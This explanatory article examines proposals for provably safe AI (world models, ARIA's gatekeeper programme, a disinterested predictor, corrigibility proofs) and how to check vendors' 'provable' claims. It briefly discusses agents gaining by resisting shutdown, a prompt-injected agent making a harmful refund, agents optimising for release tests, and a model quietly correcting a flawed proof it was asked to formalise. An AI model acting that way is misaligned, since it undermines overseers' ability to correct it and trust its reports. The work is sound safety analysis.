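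A good verifier can also receive the wrong problem. One of Yin's verifiers passed all 42 of its unit tests, but the language model it was meant to check gave it the wrong subproblems. Yin also describes a system in which Lean checks each step of a model's reasoning, but the model writes the statements that Lean checks. The preprint's contribution is mainly conceptual, and the verification set-up did not improve accuracy in two of its four case studies.

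### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to require a safety proof for each action builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Such code comes with a proof that running it will meet a given specification. Under the proposal, secure hardware would enforce the proof requirement. For example, a DNA synthesis machine would make a sequence only if it came with a proof of safety. AI systems would write the code and the proofs, while people would remain in charge of the specifications, with help from AI.

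Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most deployed software would be ordinary code rather than neural networks. Networks would learn useful algorithms, and AI tools would then rewrite these as code that is easier to verify. This would remove the learned part from the product, but somebody would first have to extract what the network had learned. Nobody has done this for a large language model, or hand-written a program that understands customers' emails as well as one does.

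Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a broader family of approaches that share three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

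For example, a specification might require that a warehouse robot never be moving when it touches a person. In the assumed world model, the robot drives at 1 metre per second, stops within half a second of detecting someone, and shares the warehouse with people who move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. While the robot is stopping, it travels at most 0.5 metres and the person at most 1 metre. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 1.5 metres, a verifier can prove that it meets the specification. A neural network can plan the robot's route without affecting the proof, as long as the network can't override the brakes or the sensors that trigger them.

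### Modelling people and defining harm

The robot's world model doesn't predict what people will do, and nobody has a mathematical model that reliably does this for one person, let alone a society. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using conservative models, which allow for more than can really happen. The robot's model, for example, allows for people walking in any direction at any moment. They also propose using several world models at once, to cover uncertainty about which is right.

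Conservative models can make a system useless. If the model allowed for people moving at 10 metres per second, the robot would have to brake at a distance of 5.5 metres, and in a busy warehouse it might never move. For a chatbot, the model would have to cover whatever readers might do with an answer. If it allowed for everything they might do, the chatbot could be proved safe only by never answering.

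Harm is also hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this but point to existing theoretical proposals, and they suggest defining harm separately for each context or using several definitions together. In a warehouse, a workable definition of harm is a moving robot touching a person. No similarly simple rule separates safe DNA sequences from dangerous ones, because a sequence's effect depends on biology that scientists only partly understand.

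Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with problems that are easy to specify, such as making it impossible to get into a computer without valid credentials. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a forum post, likewise suggests starting from verified software such as microkernels and adding guarantees on top. It accepts that guarantees about physical systems can only be approximate. These are good approaches for tasks with clear limits, but they don't show how to prove a general-purpose assistant safe.

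### What happened to the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this approach through a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple led at first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) describes the original goal as a "gatekeeper" AI that would understand the consequences of another AI system's actions and keep that system within agreed specifications.

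ARIA has since cancelled a phase of machine-learning research that it had planned to run from early 2026 to the end of 2027. It had not yet chosen a team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this research to mathematical tools that any AI system could use.

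ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, again gives rapid progress as the reason. ARIA had originally hoped to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI, but it no longer believes developers will keep high-risk models from becoming openly available.

Nora Ammann, the new director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme now aims to help large numbers of AI agents write and verify software, so that critical systems can better withstand attacks. As agents take over the search for proofs, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to check carefully.

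The results ARIA describes are mostly groundwork. In a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, researchers interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising applications, which they are now developing with companies. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections between critical systems. This would be valuable, but the proof would cover the firewall's code, not the AI that wrote it. The programme ends in December 2027.

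### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the network differently so that it is unlikely to become dangerous. Ordinary language models learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human goals along with it. The proposed predictor would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its training data would record "a customer wrote that the vase arrived broken" as a fact, and the predictor would treat "the vase arrived broken" as a hypothesis and assign it a probability.

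"Disinterested" means that the predictor has no stake in what its predictions bring about. For example, if a forecast that a bank will fail is published, worried customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Rewarding the predictor when its published forecasts come true would therefore reward it for causing events it could predict. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by training on a fixed set of data, with no reward for anything that happens after release. A guardrail written in ordinary code then uses the predictor's estimates to withhold any answer that would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much.

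They call a predictor dangerous if its answers would still raise the odds of that harm beyond a set limit despite the guardrail. Their main theorem is

$$\Pr[\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}] \;\le\; C \times R.$$

The definition of $R$ groups randomly initialised predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their predictions are from the ideal ones. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. Training can make that share at most $C$ times larger. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

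The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. The result's usefulness depends on whether $C \times R$ is small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. They expect $C$ to be small because nothing in the training rewards dangerous behaviour, and $R$ to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies would have to miss a danger 100 times for each of 100 users. If the misses were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

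The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the figure is only an illustration. But real errors could be far from independent, since one network produces all 10,000 judgements. A single mistake, such as treating a certain kind of flattery as harmless, might cause every miss. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of $R$ by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that $R$ is small.

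For the argument to apply to a real trained model, several things would have to be true:

- **Data:** The training data must separate what people said from what is true. Bengio and colleagues state requirements for this step but don't provide a finished algorithm.
- **Training:** Nothing may reward the model for the effects of its answers. This excludes training on users' approval, a standard step for current chatbots.
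- **Rarity:** Dangerous predictors must be rare at every level of loss, and training must not make them much more common.
- **Ideal predictor:** Even perfect predictions must be safe behind the guardrail. Many answers that each add a small risk could together add a large one.
- **Neutrality:** Nobody may have chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer the model towards harm.

The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, several predictors that interact, or agents that use the predictor. It measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, so a predictor could recommend a poisonous drug without counting as dangerous if the data contained no hint that the drug was poisonous.

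### An agent that puts the off switch first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves results about corrigible agents, which let people correct them or shut them down. In the simplest case, the agent can act immediately, wait for a person to approve or stop the action, or shut itself down. It receives separate scores for waiting, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects and doing its task, and it maximises their weighted sum.

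Suppose the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Waiting scores 10 points and acting without permission scores −10, a difference of 20. The agent could gain at most 19 points by acting without permission: 12 for truthfulness, 5 for side effects and 2 for the task. Waiting is therefore always better. Nayebi proves this for any weights that are far enough apart, whereas an agent rewarded only for its task might gain by resisting shutdown.

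A real model would have to meet demanding conditions:

- **Structure:** It must actually choose actions by this weighted sum. Current language models don't contain five separate scores unless developers add them.
- **Accuracy:** Its learned scores must be close to the true ones. With the weights above, perfect planning and the most favourable value of one remaining constant, guaranteeing a failure rate below 1% would require the total score to be within about 0.0016 points in every possible situation.
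- **Language:** Its messages must have exact truth conditions. In the theorem they come from a small formal language, which is much simpler than English.
- **Oversight:** For people to benefit, the overseer must stop the agent whenever the available information favours stopping. Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can otherwise do more harm than good.

Another theorem covers agents that act over many steps and create other agents. It allows the learned scores to have a small average error, which is easier to measure than the worst error. But the measured average is reliable only for situations like those in the data, and Nayebi acknowledges that data coverage and generalisation remain unsolved.

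The paper's definition of a working off switch shows how hard it is to formalise an ordinary idea. The switch works if an agent that waits and then receives a stop command ends up in a shutdown state. But the set of shutdown states includes every state an agent can reach this way. Taken literally, this definition means the switch works in every state, so the agent could never lose points for breaking it. In the one-round game, the separate penalty for acting without permission still protects the switch.

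Nayebi (2026) examines what an agent's performance can prove about its internals in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*. Suppose an agent has to bet in two situations that look identical now, but earlier observations show that the right bets are different. An agent that does well in both must have remembered something about those observations. Nayebi's theorems require near-optimal average performance on specified sets of tasks, and they don't apply to information that the tasks never test. They show only that an agent has particular knowledge, which it could still use to do harm.

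A shutdown mechanism doesn't have to depend on what an agent has learned. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) recommends a separate shutdown module that is small and simple enough to verify, and ideally works even if the designers have made large mistakes elsewhere. The refund company could build one by letting its staff cut off the assistant's access to the payment software. The company could then try to prove that no payment goes through after the cut-off, but the staff would still have to notice that something was wrong.

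## How should a vendor's claim of proof be checked?

If the refund company proved that no payment goes through after the cut-off, it could truthfully advertise that result. Many companies that sell "provable" AI have a similarly narrow result but promise something much broader. To tell whether a promise goes beyond the proof, a reader can look in the company's publications for the six parts of a proved claim (object, property, inputs, assumptions, strength and checker) and note which are missing.

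### Five companies' claims

In August 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with a customer's written policy. In the launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), AWS also promises "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations".

In July 2025, the start-up Harmonic launched Aristotle, which writes mathematical proofs in Lean. In its press release, Harmonic called it "the only AI model built from the ground up to be hallucination-free".

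In a January 2026 press release, Logical Intelligence described Aleph, which writes machine-checkable proofs about software, as "available today" and Kona, a broader reasoning system, as "forthcoming". The company's product page *Kona 1.0* advertises "Certainty, Not Probability" and claims that Kona "replaces trust with proof".

Pramaana Labs translates tax rules and medical protocols into formal logic. When it announced $27 million in funding in June 2026, it claimed that its system "has never produced a confidently wrong verified answer" (Pramaana Labs, 2026). The company will spend part of the money on training the models that do the translating and proving.

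CleverThis makes the boldest claim about transparency. In *Measure the mind*, its roadmap for 2026 to 2028, the company writes of its reasoning engine, "The chain of thought it shows is provably the one it used." The sentence is in the present tense, but CleverThis marks every milestone for the engine as "Planned".

| | Object | Property | Inputs | Assumptions | Strength | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
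| AWS checks | Statements translated from one answer | Agreement with the customer's policy | English text that the policy's variables can express | Correct rules and translation | Proof in the solver's step; "up to 99%" overall | A solver that AWS runs |
| Aristotle | One formal theorem | It follows from the axioms | Mathematical questions | The theorem means what the user asked | Proof | Lean, which anyone can run |
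| Kona | Not stated | Actions are "valid, safe, and permissible" | "All possible states of a system" | Not stated | "Proof" | Not stated |
| Pramaana | One answer | It follows from the encoded rules | Questions about tax, health and finance | Correct rules and translation | Proof for each answer; "never" wrong so far | A proof engine; outside access not stated |
| CleverThis | A planned reasoning engine | The reasoning shown is the reasoning used | Not stated | Not stated | "Provably"; a target of 100% | A planned automatic scorer |

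"Not stated" means the company's pages cited here don't include that information. The assumptions for Aristotle and Pramaana follow from how the products work.

### Two claims that hold up

Harmonic's claim about the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is easy to check. According to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content*, the company published its complete proofs on GitHub, where anyone can download them and run them through Lean. The competition has only six problems, so a mathematician can also compare each formal statement with the original question.

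AWS makes another strong claim about Policy in AgentCore, a separate product that sits between an AI agent and its tools. Whenever the agent tries to use a tool, an ordinary program checks the request against written rules. *Prove It, Part 1*, by AWS staff (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), states that this enforcement "cannot be bypassed by prompt injection, hallucination, or bugs in your agent code". The claim is plausible because the program applies rules, such as the one about refunds over $200, without depending on the agent's reasoning. But it holds only if the agent has no other route to the tool. Even then, an attacker could trick the agent into making a harmful request that the rules allow, such as a $150 refund to a fraudster.

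### From a proved output to a proved mind

Harmonic's press release goes beyond proved mathematics and calls Aristotle the most reliable model for "high-stakes, real-world applications". The company's chief executive was more careful in an interview quoted in TechBriefly's *This startup claims it has solved AI hallucination problem* (2025), where he limited the guarantee to "quantitative reasoning domains". Lean can check a theorem about a drug dose, but not whether the patient's recorded weight is right.

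Even within mathematics, Aristotle can mistranslate the user's question into Lean and so prove the wrong theorem. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, March 2026) reports a test on 823 textbook problems. Aristotle produced a verified proof for 97.6% of them but stated the right theorem for only 67.3%, so about 250 of the proofs didn't establish what the problem asked.

One problem in the test asked for a proof that a balance with weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can weigh any whole number in exactly one way. An object weighing 5, for example, balances when the 3 and the 1 are beside it and the 9 is on the other side. Aristotle proved that there is always a way but left out that there is only one. The test is self-published, promotes a rival tool and doesn't explain how the theorems were judged, so the exact percentages need independent confirmation.

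Other sources confirm that the problem is common. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of formal problem statements, reports 291 corrections to statements that didn't match the intended mathematics. Logical Intelligence found 28 errors in PutnamBench, a standard test for provers, and the test's maintainers accepted all the corrections.

A verified theorem also doesn't confirm the written argument that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that

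$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1.$$

The flawed proof factored $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which gives −1 at $x = 0$, where the true value is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model instead used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only the original argument and Lean's approval might have believed the argument was right.

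Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one case, the paper's estimate needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the paper needs the same review as any other. A vendor that displays a model's reasoning next to a Lean certificate would have to show separately that the two match.

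### From a benchmark score to a guarantee

AWS's launch post doesn't explain how the company measured the 99%. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), another AWS announcement from the same month, describes the figure as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". A checker that approved everything would detect 100% of correct responses, so a buyer also needs to know how many wrong responses AWS's checker approves.

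Suppose a chatbot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the checker approves 891 (99%) of the right ones. If it also approves 20 of the wrong ones, 2.2% of the approved answers are wrong. If it approves only one wrong answer, 0.1% are wrong. The advertised 99% is the same in both cases because it counts only right answers.

Buliani and colleagues write that with automated reasoning "there is no confidence interval". This is true of the solver's step but not of the translation before it. According to AWS's launch post, customers can set a confidence threshold for the translation.

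AWS's technical documentation is much more precise than its advertising. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* shows the limits of a "valid" result through the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim a homework extension. The service might approve the claim if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The checks also only report their findings, so the customer's own software has to stop a wrong answer from reaching the user.

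Pramaana's "never" is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were checked. If people had carefully checked 3,000 verified answers and found no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 0.1%. With 10 answers, it would be 26%. The press release doesn't give the number of answers checked or identify who judged whether they were right. It states that the system refuses to answer when it has no proof, but not how often this happens. The refusal rate matters because a system could avoid all errors by refusing every question.

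Tax law shows why a proof for each answer isn't enough. In the United States, people can deduct the cost of a home office only if they use the space exclusively for business. A proof engine can apply this rule, but someone has to decide whether a desk where a child does homework once a week still qualifies. Lawsky (2024), in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, supports writing tax rules in formal languages but doesn't argue that law could be entirely code.

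### From a logged step to a faithful one

CleverThis plans to break each output into separate claims and link every claim to a source. This could catch invented facts, but it wouldn't show which facts led to the answer.

The roadmap allots two months to measuring whether the reasoning shown matches the reasoning used, and six weeks to detecting explanations made up afterwards. Researchers have no general method for either. Even a 100% score on CleverThis's own tests would be a measurement of only the cases it tried. The roadmap includes a warning about part of this problem, which is that developers and agents will start to optimise for any test that decides a release.

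One of CleverThis's release conditions is also weaker than it sounds. It requires a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 0 decibels, where signal is claims with a source and noise is claims without one. Zero decibels means equal amounts of each, so an output could meet this condition with half its claims lacking a source. A separate, far stricter condition requires a source for 99% of claims.

*Reasoner, a startup from Crashlytics’ cofounder, claims a breakthrough* (Meyer, 2024) reports that the start-up Reasoner offered "full traceability" in 2024. Its software turns documents into a map of facts and links each fact to its source text, which helps a lawyer check whether a contract contains a given clause. But the software uses language models to interpret the documents, and a link can't reveal a clause that the models overlooked. Reasoner also claimed more than 90% accuracy on two benchmarks,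 a claim that Fortune could not independently verify.

### From a theorem about a model to the product

Kona is an energy-based model, which gives each possible solution a number called its energy and searches for a solution with low energy. If the energy function is learned, an error in it could give a harmful action low energy. Even a proof that Kona had found the lowest-energy solution wouldn't rule this out.

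Logical Intelligence's public demonstration began with sudoku, which has a complete set of rules. A short program can check a finished grid by looking at its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Safety in a factory or a power network is harder to check because no complete list of rules defines it. The company's chief executive said that Kona learns by "recognizing and correcting its own mistakes", but the press release doesn't include the share of mistakes it fixes or the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones.

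The claims about Aleph are more specific. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* lists more than 12,000 lines of machine-checked proof for ArkLib, a cryptographic library connected with the Ethereum blockchain. On another page, *Aleph Prover*, the company concedes that "most AI outputs still cannot be formally verified for correctness".

Some promoters cite theorems without connecting them to a working system. Republic World's *Invention Disrupts AI Model Proof Gap, Agentic Boards, Agent Evaluation, AGI Oversight*, a promotional article from May 2026, says an invention makes several problems, including AI safety and hallucination, "All Provable". The article mentions formal theorems but doesn't state their assumptions, and its disclaimer reads "Not certified. Values illustrative."

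*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) is a good example of a careful claim. It describes a method in which AI agents translate a program into a formal language and a verifier checks proofs about the translation. The paper calls this "formal program reasoning" rather than end-to-end verification because there is no complete proof that the translation is correct.

### What happened when people tested strong claims

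In their 2024 study *Hallucination-Free?*, Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested legal research tools. LexisNexis had advertised linked citations free of hallucinations, and Thomson Reuters had claimed that its tools avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted legal content. The researchers wrote 202 questions, registered their plan in advance and scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it.

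Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4, which had no legal database. LexisNexis's promise covered only its citations, and an answer can link to a real case and still misdescribe it. Thomson Reuters didn't give the researchers access to the Westlaw tool at first, so the first version of the study covered a different product.

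These results are now old. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of ChatGPT, three newer legal tools and practising lawyers. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the comparison can't show whether their tools had improved.

Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI product that summarises patients' records, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. To support that rate with 95% confidence, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and the company settled in September 2024 without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing. Under the settlement, Pieces must explain what its advertised metrics mean and how it calculates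 them, or have an independent auditor confirm them.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought similar cases:

- **DoNotPay** advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.
- **IntelliVision** claimed that its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged in December 2024 that it lacked the evidence.
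- **Workado** advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than tossing a coin.

All three companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. In December 2025, the FTC withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, whose software could write fake reviews. That case concerned what customers might do with the product, and the withdrawal didn't change the rule that companies need evidence for their own claims.

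### Evidence must come before the advertisement

Under a 1984 FTC policy statement, a company must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before it publishes it. If it has none, the advertisement breaks the rule even if the claim later turns out to be true. How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on how much harm a false claim could do and on what experts in the field would expect.

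The rule is stricter when a company cites evidence in an advertisement. A company that writes "tests prove" must already have tests that prove the claim. By the same reasoning, a company that advertises "provably correct" answers should already have proofs, but none of the cases above required the FTC to decide what "provable" means for an AI system. Vague boasts that no one can test, known as puffery, are generally exempt, and a company might argue that a slogan such as "Certainty, Not Probability" is puffery.

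### What vendors can keep secret

Vendors have good reasons not to publish everything. Competitors could copy a model from its weights, and logs of real cases could expose customers' private information. If a vendor published all its test questions, attackers could study them, and later models might learn the answers in training.

Companies could also fairly object that critics undervalue narrow proofs. Buliani and colleagues report about 260,000 lines of machine-checked proof for the AWS software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), five journals have accepted papers based on proofs from the start-up Axiom Math. These results are valuable on their own, and the companies would not make them more so by also calling their AI systems provably honest.

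A vendor can publish almost everything a buyer needs without releasing weights or customer data. This includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested version, the exact property, the assumptions and the name of the checker. For a test, the vendor can state how many cases it used, where they came from, who judged them, and how many ended in an error or a refusal. An auditor bound by confidentiality can examine the rest, as the Pieces settlement allows. Where the amount of computation is acceptable, a zero-knowledge proof can confirm a test score without revealing the weights.

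### Questions for a buyer or journalist

The example answers below are about the refund assistant. A vendor that gives the good answers may offer a less impressive product than its competitors advertise, but customers can check what they are buying.

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| What have you proved, and about which version? | "Build 4.2 of the payment software never releases more than $200 without a manager's signature." | "Our AI is provably safe." |
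| Which inputs does the proof cover? | "Every email, because the payment software never reads them." | "All realistic conversations." |
| What do we still have to trust? | "The signing key, the bank's software and your own review of the rules." | "Nothing. It's mathematics." |
| Who can check the result without you? | "Anyone who has Lean. The theorem and proof are public." | "A second AI model reviews every answer." |
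| Where does your accuracy figure come from? | "Your staff checked 5,000 random decisions and found 3 errors, so we claim an error rate below 0.16%." | "Up to 99% in internal tests." |
| Does the written reasoning show why the assistant decided? | "It shows what the model wrote. We can't prove that it is complete." | "Yes, we log every step." |
| What happens when a check fails? | "The software holds the reply and sends the case to a person." | "The dashboard shows a warning." |
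| Can we use all of this today? | "The payment limit works now. Automatic correction of mistakes is planned for next year." | "It's part of our platform vision." |

The fourth question is a good place to start. *Position* (2026) points out that approval from a learned model is only probabilistic, so if the vendor's checker is one, the vendor should give the checker's error rate instead of calling the result a proof.
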